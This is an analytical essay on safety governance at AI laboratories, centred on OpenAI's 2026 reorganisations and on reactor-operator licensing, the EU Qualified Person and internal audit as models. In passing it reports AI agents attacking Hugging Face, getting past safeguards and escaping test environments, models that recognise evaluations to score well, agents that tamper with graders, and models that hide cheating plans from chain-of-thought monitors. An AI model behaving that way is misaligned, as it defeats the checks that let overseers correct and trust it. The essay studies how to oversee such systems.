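David Robinson thinks the laboratories have been looking for expertise in too few places. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he resigned and gave his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

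Robinson criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards as they appear. He thinks this worked well for chatbots. But the approach depends on failures, which get bigger as systems become more capable, and at some point one may be irreversible. If people permanently lose control of a system, the company won't be able to apply the lesson to a next version. So Robinson asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to a news report on the essay quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

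In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson argues that AI laboratories have not built the redundancy that keeps one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He does not expect people to be perfect, and gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box. Passengers are still safe because the airline and the airport have other checks in place. Nuclear plants work in a similar way. He says plenty of people in other fields could show the laboratories how to do this.

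Few of those people seem to work at OpenAI. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air, stopping reactors from melting down, or helping a financial system to grow without a crash, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay. He was describing only the colleagues he had met, and OpenAI may well employ such people in security or in its data centres. But he was among the longest-serving employees and his work brought him into contact with many teams, so he would probably have met one if many had worked on safety.

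His best example is an alarm at OpenAI that did not lead to a quick shutdown. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but another agent later got past them. The monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since told reporters that it is improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Better monitoring is welcome, but the monitoring system did raise the alarm in this case. OpenAI had no working automatic stop, and nobody stepped in quickly.

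Robinson can judge OpenAI's procedures better than the behaviour of its models. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team explained the technical teams' work to the public. The same piece says he is more believable because he joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk, but it also raises the possibility that three years there left him with some of the company's assumptions. Neither point weakens his account of how launches were run, since someone who has put together 12 safety reports would know how late the evidence arrives and who is still editing it the night before.

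A more serious objection is that nuclear power and aviation also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* supports Robinson's proposal, and describes how these industries based their rules on disasters that killed thousands of people. If so, a laboratory that hires their experts can learn from those accidents but may still have its own. I think the objection is only partly right, because many of the lessons are about tired staff, ignored alarms and managers trying to meet a schedule, and these problems are much the same in any industry.

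Robinson also blames the culture, which he says lacks the humility that dangerous technology requires. This makes his remedy harder to carry out, because a few reactor engineers who join a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" may adopt its pace rather than change it. He wrote that his colleagues were usually too busy to consider major changes, and concluded that the pressure would have to come from outside. He thinks new rules would not be enough on their own, though he told WBOI that government could make redundancy an expectation.

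### The licensed reactor operator

The rules for individual employees at nuclear plants give the vague phrase "nuclear-level safeguards" a specific meaning. In the United States, nobody may work the controls of a commercial reactor without a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Part 55 of the commission's regulations sets out the licensing rules and distinguishes between operators, who handle the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations, so some of the details below may change.

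Training for a first licence typically takes well over a year. Candidates study reactor physics and the plant's systems and procedures, and practise on a simulator that copies the control room they will work in. The plant's owner must certify that the candidate has finished the training and that it needs her as an operator. A doctor must examine her. She must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on an approved simulator.

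She then takes a written examination and an operating test. The written examination for operators usually has 75 questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, and senior operators answer 25 more. In the operating test, examiners watch candidates carry out tasks and respond to faults on the simulator. The plant's owner may draft the examination, but the NRC has to approve it, so the owner cannot quietly make it easier when short of staff.

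A nuclear operator's licence lasts six years and covers only the plant named on it. An operator who moves to another plant needs a new licence, although the NRC may waive some of the testing for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant. Even experienced operators must therefore show that they understand the new plant, whereas AI laboratories treat experience at a rival as a reason to let someone start immediately.

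An operator must also keep in practice. To remain active, she has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. If she falls short, she must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before she can resume her duties alone. She takes an operating test every year and a written test in each training cycle, which lasts no more than two years.

Under an industry standard that the NRC endorses, plants make the reactor operator responsible for shutting the reactor down if she judges that its safety is in jeopardy, or if the instruments pass a limit at which it should have shut itself down and it has not. She does not need to consult an executive first. Federal rules also forbid the company from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve a step that breaks the plant's licence conditions if it is needed immediately to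 protect the public and no permitted step would obviously do so.

Restarting a reactor takes more people than stopping it, because staff must first review why it shut down. This imbalance is deliberate, because a company can absorb the cost of many unnecessary shutdowns but may not survive one failure to stop.

The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for a deliberate violation, false statements in her application, failed drug or alcohol tests, or conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. Her employer cannot protect her if she cuts a corner for its benefit, so she has a good reason to refuse when it asks.

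### The Qualified Person

EU medicines law has a closer equivalent to the signature on a model release. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code for human medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. A Qualified Person must certify each batch before the company can sell it.

The directive requires a university course, normally lasting at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. The directive then requires at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer, in work that includes analysing medicines and checking their quality. A longer degree can shorten this period.

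European countries have no common examination, and their national authorities check in different ways whether a candidate meets the requirements. In Britain, which kept the role after leaving the EU, three professional bodies assess candidates, partly by interview. An interviewer might describe a contaminated batch, or a manager who wants a batch shipped by five o'clock, and ask what the candidate would do. For work that depends heavily on judgement, this may be a better test than a written paper.

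The Qualified Person confirms that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with the law, including good manufacturing practice, and that the batch matches its marketing authorisation. This authorisation is the official approval that specifies what the medicine contains, how the company makes it and which tests it must pass. She may rely on other people's test results and on audits of suppliers, since no one person could repeat all the work. But only a Qualified Person can certify the batch, and she records the certification in a register that inspectors can read for at least five years afterwards.

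The batch stays in quarantine until she signs, so she can refuse it by withholding her signature, without a company meeting. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice also limits what she can certify. If something unexpected happened during production, she may certify the batch only after somebody has investigated the effect, and only if the batch meets all its registered specifications.

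A manufacturer pays its Qualified Person and could try to replace one who refuses too many batches, but the law makes this less attractive. The successor must have the same qualifications and takes on the same legal duty, and the company must tell the regulator immediately if the replacement is unexpected. An inspector who hears that a Qualified Person left in the same week as a disputed batch will want to know why. By comparison, Anthropic's policy does not require it to tell anyone outside the company when it replaces its Responsible Scaling Officer.

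The directive leaves the penalties to national governments. They must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings against her begin. She can therefore lose the right to do the job throughout the country, not only at the company where she failed. A related British system, the Senior Managers Regime, assigns personal duties to named bank executives.

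### Where the comparison breaks down

Both professions check against standards that other people have already worked out. The operator has a list of limits for temperature, pressure and power, and engineers can explain what will happen if the reactor exceeds them. The Qualified Person has a specification. If a tablet must contain between 95 and 105 milligrams of a drug and the laboratory finds 90, she knows that the tablet fails the specification.

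Frontier models have no such specification. A laboratory may set a threshold for help with cyberattacks, but evaluators cannot list every way a model might provide it. Testing a model's own intentions is harder still. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports Robinson's concern that the latest models may recognise a test, behave well to score highly, and act quite differently in use. Drug chemists and reactor inspectors do not have this problem, because tablets and reactors cannot detect that they are being tested.

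A second difference, which the popular comparison with nuclear plants tends to obscure, is that neither the reactor operator nor the Qualified Person decides whether the product is safe in principle. The NRC approves a reactor's design long before an operator runs it, and medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits and harms before a Qualified Person sees a commercial batch. A new frontier model is a new product rather than another batch of an approved one, so the person who approves it has to make that decision herself. She may have only a few weeks to answer a question that a medicines regulator would answer after years of clinical trials.

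An examination would also be hard to write. Examiners need an agreed body of knowledge, and specialists in AI safety still disagree about basic matters, such as what a good result on an alignment test proves. If the government began licensing safety leaders in 2026, the examination might test methods that soon stopped working. Licensing would also make the shortage worse for a time, because laboratories could hire only people who had passed.

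Even a good licensing system does not guarantee a good workplace culture. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after it found that operators had been sleeping on duty. The operators were trained and had passed their examinations, but their managers had tolerated the habit. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI is also largely about culture, and licensing staff would not resolve it.

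### Discipline before the science is finished

The laboratories do not have to wait for a mature science before they adopt the habits of a mature profession. In the United States, Congress required licences for nuclear reactor operators in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant began to produce electricity. Physicists in 1954 understood a chain reaction much better than anyone now understands the inside of a frontier model, but they had almost no experience of running large commercial plants, and many of the accidents that later shaped the rules had not yet happened.

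The industry also had to learn how to deal with failures that nobody had predicted. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The licensed operators mistakenly thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Their procedures assumed they would first identify the type of accident. Afterwards, the NRC had plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. Operators now act to restore cooling if the core is too hot or the water too low, and can look for the cause later.

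A laboratory could use the same principle without solving alignment. An engineer who sees an agent contact an unknown outside system can stop it before she knows whether it is confused, has a badly written task or is pursuing a goal of its own. For this she needs written authority to stop the run, a recently tested switch, and an assurance that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. A training run is in some ways easier to stop than a reactor, which stays hot and needs cooling after it has shut down. When a run is stopped, the main loss is time, at least if the agent has not already caused trouble elsewhere. Under such a rule, OpenAI's delay of two and a half hours between the alarm and the stop would have been a clear breach of procedure, whatever the agent's motives.

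The Qualified Person's most useful habit is checking that the batch on the lorry is the one described in the papers. In an AI laboratory, somebody could certify that the model, tools, filters and group of users in a planned release match those the evaluators tested. If the product team had since added a browser, she would withhold the certificate until someone repeated the relevant tests. She would catch a common and avoidable kind of error, and the company already has most of the knowledge she would need. Her certificate would not mean that the model is safe, which may be beyond anyone to certify at present.

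Practice in a simulated control room would also transfer well. OpenAI and its competitors now have real incidents to build exercises from, and a new Head of Preparedness could spend her first weeks working through these exercises before she faces a live incident. This would be slower than having her start on live incidents right away, but it would show whether she can make a decision with incomplete information while an impatient executive presses her for an answer, which an ordinary job interview cannot do very well.

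Some technical researchers also ask for clearer procedures. Korbak and colleagues, who studied models' reasoning and behaviour at OpenAI, call well-defined internal procedures part of "an essential safety mechanism". They mean procedures that protect open disagreement and work with outside experts, rather than a control-room manual, but in both cases staff need to know beforehand what they are allowed to do.

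A neat procedure might make a weak test look stronger than it is. If a model can recognise an evaluation, three signatures on the result are no better than one, because all three people relied on the same misleading evidence. Redundancy helps when the checks can fail independently. Robinson seems to accept this, since he separately calls for new science. Before companies build significantly more capable systems, he wants them to be able to show that a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching. Reactor engineers can help a laboratory respond to an alarm, but they have no method for showing how a model will behave when unobserved.

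The Qualified Person offers a precedent for handling the shortage. When the European Community created the role in 1975, few people could have fully met the new requirements, so the law allowed those already doing the job to continue. Newcomers needed the specified education and experience. A similar arrangement would let laboratories keep their current people while they train others, perhaps with a year in evaluations, a year in security and some months in a nuclear control room or at an airline. The drawback is that the first generation of certified safety leaders would come almost entirely from the culture that Robinson wants to change.

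## The case for placing safety staff inside model development

Experienced safety staff are scarce, so where a laboratory places them matters. It can keep them in a separate team that reviews models as they near release, or place them among the researchers building the next model. OpenAI has moved towards the second arrangement several times, most recently in July 2026.

### What early involvement can change

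By the time a model reaches its final tests, its developers have chosen the training data, the internal design and the behaviour that training rewards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* explains that a safety team that joins at this point can still find problems, but too late to influence many of the decisions that shaped the model. The team can ask for filters or tighter limits on access, or recommend against the release, but it can't easily ask for a different model because that might mean repeating months of training.

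Developers have to filter training data and design rewards early. Suppose researchers train an agent on coding tasks that are scored by a program. If the agent can get full marks by tampering with that program, training will teach it to tamper. A safety researcher who works on the training run might notice this in the first week and fix the program. An evaluator who first sees the finished model has to discover the tampering, trace its cause, and persuade somebody to pay for more training. She may never discover it if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

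Early development choices also affect what evidence evaluators will have. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans and often went on cheating. A developer could add such a penalty with good intentions and make later safety checks less reliable. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak investigated why the reasoning of its Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to Korbak and colleagues. Someone without detailed knowledge of how OpenAI trained those models would have struggled to do this.

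Laboratories choose a model's basic design, or architecture, even earlier. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Korbak and his two colleagues had raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new architectures, which could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Laboratories guard these designs closely. Anthropic recently agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share architectures with them. While designs remain secret, only people who work at a laboratory can object to a dangerous one before the company builds it.

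Early involvement would also have helped in the fictional browser case, because a safety engineer on the product team could have asked for a new test well before the launch meeting.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

Zeff was the first to report, in Wired on 10 July, that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese. She had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, so both managers directly above Jain are also responsible for research.

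PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo in which Chen gave staff his reasons. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He added in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

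Speed is a serious argument for placing safety staff inside model development. A three-week safety test takes up a small part of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week one. If the safety team starts only when the researchers have finished, it will either delay every launch or shorten its tests. If it works alongside the researchers, it can prepare the tests while the model is still training and try them on early versions, so that the final review mostly confirms what the staff already know.

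But OpenAI sets its own release schedule and could also have reduced the coordination problem by releasing models less often. In his memo, Chen treats the faster pace as something safety staff must adapt to. Readers who think the pace itself is the main danger won't be persuaded by this part of his case, even if they agree that safety staff should start earlier.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week, and Zeff notes that the company itself reported concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour in the model compared with its predecessors. This supports Chen's case, since researchers can deal with such behaviour most directly during training. It also shows that finding a problem, at whatever stage, does not mean a company will hold the model back.

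The reorganisation is too recent to judge by its results. Wired reported it before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and OpenAI must have trained the models involved under the old structure. The change did have some immediate drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a later Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research lead, which raises doubt about whether the first attempt worked well.

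### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement quoted in both *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer Head of Preparedness, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'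 process* (Dent, 2026). When Constantin added OpenAI's denial on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, the work continues and senior people each handle a different kind of risk. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is largely over whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team. An outsider could settle this only by learning things such as whether the specialists share a budget, meet regularly, and write their reports together.

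The answer matters because someone has to notice when a model falls just below several thresholds at once. Constantin's main criticism is that no single team now sees the whole picture. By OpenAI's account, Jain presumably does, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work, so she has less time for this than someone whose only job is preparedness. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, one of the senior posts named in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also vacant.

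When safety work is divided by subject, a specialist in biological risk who works every day with the researchers training a model will hear about a new ability sooner than a general team would. This could also give each risk a clear owner, but OpenAI would need to say who the owners are, and its statement named only Jain.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave much the same reason as Chen. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that he promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" and argued that the company's technical advances require stronger safeguards.

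### Three teams that OpenAI closed earlier

OpenAI had already closed three other teams with related purposes. One was the Superalignment team, which it created in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Chen and Brockman said something very similar two years later.

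When he left, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune in August that some 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. A company that spreads this work among other teams still needs people who know how to do it.

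OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for more powerful AI. CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns* (2024) reported that the team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, which explains his departure better than the team's closure. Brundage wrote that most of his staff would join other teams and that some projects would move to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

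In early 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam had become "chief futurist". TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that a spokesperson described the closure as a routine reorganisation of the kind that happens at a fast-moving company. Some of Brundage's projects may therefore have moved twice in about 16 months.

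The teams OpenAI closed did quite different things, so their closures and the Preparedness dispute do not together show that the company has been removing its safety checks one by one. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission and did not test models for dangerous abilities, so its closure has little direct bearing on release decisions. Superalignment did research on future systems. None of the three teams had formal power to stop a launch.

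OpenAI has treated other kinds of work the same way. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company has since broken up its robotics team, placing the research under Chen and the applied work under Brockman. This makes it less likely that OpenAI is singling out safety teams. But it is not entirely reassuring, because customers and investors will notice if the robots are late, while neglected safety work may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

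Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, has given the best public account of the company's remaining safety teams. During the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he described separate groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and the rules on model behaviour, and others that carry out investigations. He said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The Verge reported the total number of safety staff in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is a substantial number, but it does not show how much influence they have over what the company builds.

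### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is Jared Kaplan, who was already chief science officer when he became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He therefore helped lead the research and also judged whether its results were safe enough to release. In 2025, however, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, was in the policy division rather than under its researchers.

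Google DeepMind also combines safety work inside model development with separate review. In 2024 it formed an AI safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, which works on the safety of its Gemini models and on longer-term research. A separate council of senior staff reviews projects against the company's principles.

Kaplan's conflict of interest was as strong as Glaese's, and perhaps stronger, because he is also a founder. But Anthropic's published policy gave his safety post a defined role in approving releases. OpenAI wrote its frameworks before it created Glaese's new post, so they give her no stated role in approving releases.

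### One manager for progress and safety

The main objection to the July reorganisation concerns who settles disagreements between safety staff and researchers. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in a small newsletter, points out that safety now reports to Glaese and that she reports to the head of research. An evaluator might want two more weeks to investigate a strange result while the researchers want to finish on time. If the two sides have different bosses, the disagreement may reach the chief executive, who hears both arguments. A shared boss can settle it first and send him a single recommendation. That recommendation may well be right, but he will not know that the two sides disagreed.

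The Safety Advisory Group should catch some of these cases, but the group relies on the reports it receives. A manager who thinks a strange result is unimportant may leave it out of the summary without meaning to hide anything.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching in very cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. NASA objected. A senior manager at the company then told its vice-president of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the vice-president withdrew the recommendation. The engineers had worked on the boosters for years, but they could not make their own managers act on the danger they had found.

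The newsletter Hyperdimensional also uses the space shuttle to argue for building safety into every part of AI development. It cites Challenger and Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003, as disasters in which safety teams raised concerns and managers ignored them. A reader replied that this shows the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that a company is safer without one. The investigators' recommendations support the reader. After Challenger, they proposed a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, and after Columbia, a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

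OpenAI has had a similar problem with early warnings. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails, sent months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The evidence comes partly from anonymous sources, and it predates the July reorganisation, so it cannot show that the new structure has failed. But it weakens the idea that hearing about problems earlier will be enough. These employees spoke up in time, and the public learned of the disagreement only because someone showed the emails to reporters.

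Brockman, like Glaese, has overlapping duties. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that he and the chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions. He also runs OpenAI's product business, as PYMNTS reported in July, so when a security measure would delay a product, he is responsible for both.

Those who favour integration reply that a separate team may have even less influence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two prominent leaders and a public promise of a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point, but Jan Leike, one of those leaders, still said it struggled for resources. A separate team also depends on developers to tell it what they are building. If developers are busy or expect the team to cause trouble, it will hear late and know less than they do. Some of its objections will then be uninformed, and developers can easily dismiss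 the others as uninformed too.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks independence alone makes a team powerful, but it does not quite justify what OpenAI did in July. The benefits of early involvement come mainly from where safety staff work and what they can see, whereas the reorganisation also changed whom they report to. A company can change one without the other. Many large firms place accountants in their business units but let the finance director decide their pay and promotion, so that a unit's manager cannot punish them for reporting bad figures. Chen could reply that people hear about decisions first from their own boss, and that staff who report elsewhere tend to be treated as outsiders. That is probably true in many companies, and it is the strongest reason for changing the reporting lines as well.

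### What evidence would favour each side

If safety staff object to fewer launches at the final review after July, they may have fixed the problems during training, or they may have learned that objecting hurts their careers. To tell these apart, an observer would also have to count the problems that appear after release or during internal use. If both numbers fell, that would be evidence for integration. If objections fell but serious incidents did not, the critics would have good reason to think that managers were settling disputes too quietly.

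Records from the training runs would be better evidence. Chen's case would be much stronger if they showed safety staff changing a reward, removing data or stopping a run, and sometimes delaying the researchers as a result. Evidence that research managers regularly refused or postponed safety staff's requests, and that the staff could not appeal to anyone above them, would support the objection. It would also help to know whether evaluators get more or less time with each model than they did before July.

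*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to records of interventions during training. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

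## The case for a separate function with a named officer

Supporters of a separate safety function can accept most of the argument for early involvement, but they object to a reviewer whose pay and promotion depend on the people who want the launch.

Suppose an evaluator asks for three more weeks to test a model. Her colleagues will all see that the launch is late and customers are waiting, but not the accident that the extra testing may have prevented. If the head of research decides her bonus, she may ask for two weeks next time and one the time after that, without ever choosing to be less careful.

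On this view, one named executive must also be accountable for approving a release. An independent reviewer keeps bad news from being suppressed, and the accountable executive has a reason to listen to it. A laboratory with only the reviewer may produce excellent reports that no executive has to answer. An executive without an independent reviewer may receive a summary from which subordinates have removed the worrying findings.

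British banks already have to separate pay in this way. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises them, requires a bank to pay its risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how the business they oversee performs. Equity is harder for a laboratory to separate than salary. OpenAI's offer to its Head of Preparedness included equity, which would presumably gain value after a successful launch, whoever set the salary. A laboratory could pay these staff entirely in cash, but it would then compete for scarce people against rivals that offer shares.

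### The three lines model

Other industries usually organise this separation through the three lines model. Operating managers are the first line and are responsible for the risks their work creates. Specialists in risk, law and compliance are the second line, and they help and challenge those managers. Internal auditors are the third line. They check everyone else's work and report to the board, because outside directors work part-time and would otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

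According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the three lines of defense model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when bank regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, although the large technology companies did have internal auditors.

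In a laboratory, the first line would include the researchers who train the model, the engineers who build its safeguards and the product managers who plan the launch. Schuett gives ultimate responsibility for the risk to the executive in charge of research or products, and advises against splitting it between several executives. The second line would be a risk team and the lawyers. A chief risk officer would be responsible for the company's risk management process. Schuett is wary of giving this work to existing technical safety or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

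In the fictional browser case, the product manager would be responsible for the risk of adding the browser. The risk team would compare the version the evaluators tested with the version customers were about to receive, and would object before the launch meeting. Months later, the auditors might pick 20 past releases and check whether anyone had made that comparison.

The model also shows that "named officer" is ambiguous. It could mean the chief risk officer, who challenges the launch, or the executive who wants the launch and owns the risk. If the risk officer approved the release herself, she would later have to review her own decision, and would have an interest in having been right. The strongest version of this view therefore names both an executive who approves the release and is accountable for it, and an officer who can block it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves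 releases jointly with the chief executive, has parts of both roles.

The profession's own definitions have become looser. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), its international body, published a new version of the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* present the model as mainly a guide for boards, with more emphasis on accountability. The second line now provides expertise and challenge, whereas in the 2020 version it oversaw the first line. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Marks prefers the new description but thinks it covers so many jobs that he can't name a board decision it would change. Information security, for example, runs some controls and advises on others. A laboratory has the same difficulty with a safeguards engineer who builds a filter and then judges whether it is good enough.

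There is little evidence that the three lines of defense model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest research covers only internal audit. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and the survey measured opinion. Critics add that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first and may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett also cites the complaint that putting several people in charge leaves no one really responsible.

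### Internal audit at a laboratory

An evaluator tests the model, while an internal auditor checks whether the company's tests, safeguards and decisions work as the company claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory could set up an internal audit team. The paper is partly intended to help companies follow the European Union's code of practice, under which they should assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

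They divide the auditors' work into three layers. An audit of the model checks whether the danger tests and filters give true results. It is closest to the source of the risk, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release, and goes out of date as users find new ways round the filters. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, logs and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already know how to check them. An audit of governance examines who makes decisions and with what information. It is the cheapest and stays valid longest, but it can miss technical problems. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, for example, had risk registers and incident policies when attackers broke in through a flaw the company knew about but had not patched.

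The paper includes a sample plan in which the auditors spend 100 days on the cyber evaluations, 100 on the filters and 80 on incident response. It also suggests that auditors could look for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, or for any documented case in which the safety framework changed a decision. They could also use a cryptographic check to confirm that the company deployed the same model the evaluators tested. This check would detect a substituted model, but it would not show whether the company had given the tested model access to a browser.

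A laboratory must also decide whether to use its own staff or an audit firm. Employees would know the company and could read sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may not trust them. An audit firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

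A laboratory's own safety engineers are the obvious people to recruit as auditors, but someone who designed a safeguard last year should not audit it this year. Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period. With so few candidates, this may mean auditors have to start with the systems and governance layers and hire outside help for the models.

Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so there might be three more releases before the next annual audit. More frequent audits take time from the same staff who run the tests. The paper therefore suggests annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for a few fast-changing risks, and automated checks of records such as logs. After an incident, a rapid review can produce limited findings in six to eight weeks. That is still about half the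 time between releases, so internal auditors can't realistically approve each one. They can tell the board whether the approval process works, but someone else must have the power to refuse a release.

Access is probably the hardest problem. Internal auditors normally expect to see everything they need, but a laboratory has good reason to restrict access to its model weights, which could be stolen. Auditors need interviews and incident records to judge more than whether a control looks well designed, and they need technical access to say much about the model itself. Gomez and colleagues propose rooms with no outside network connection, limits on how much an auditor can extract, and a log of every session. Apollo Research worked under similar limits when it examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should report that they can give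 only "limited assurance", so that directors can ask the chief executive why.

These proposals are adapted from other industries, and their authors found little sign that laboratories yet audit their governance as a whole. An audit can also become a formality. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) takes an old worry about external audits, that a company's reputation depends more on being seen to have an audit than on its substance, and applies it to internal ones. To guard against this, the board could publish how many of the auditors' findings the company had fixed, and how late.

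### What would count as control

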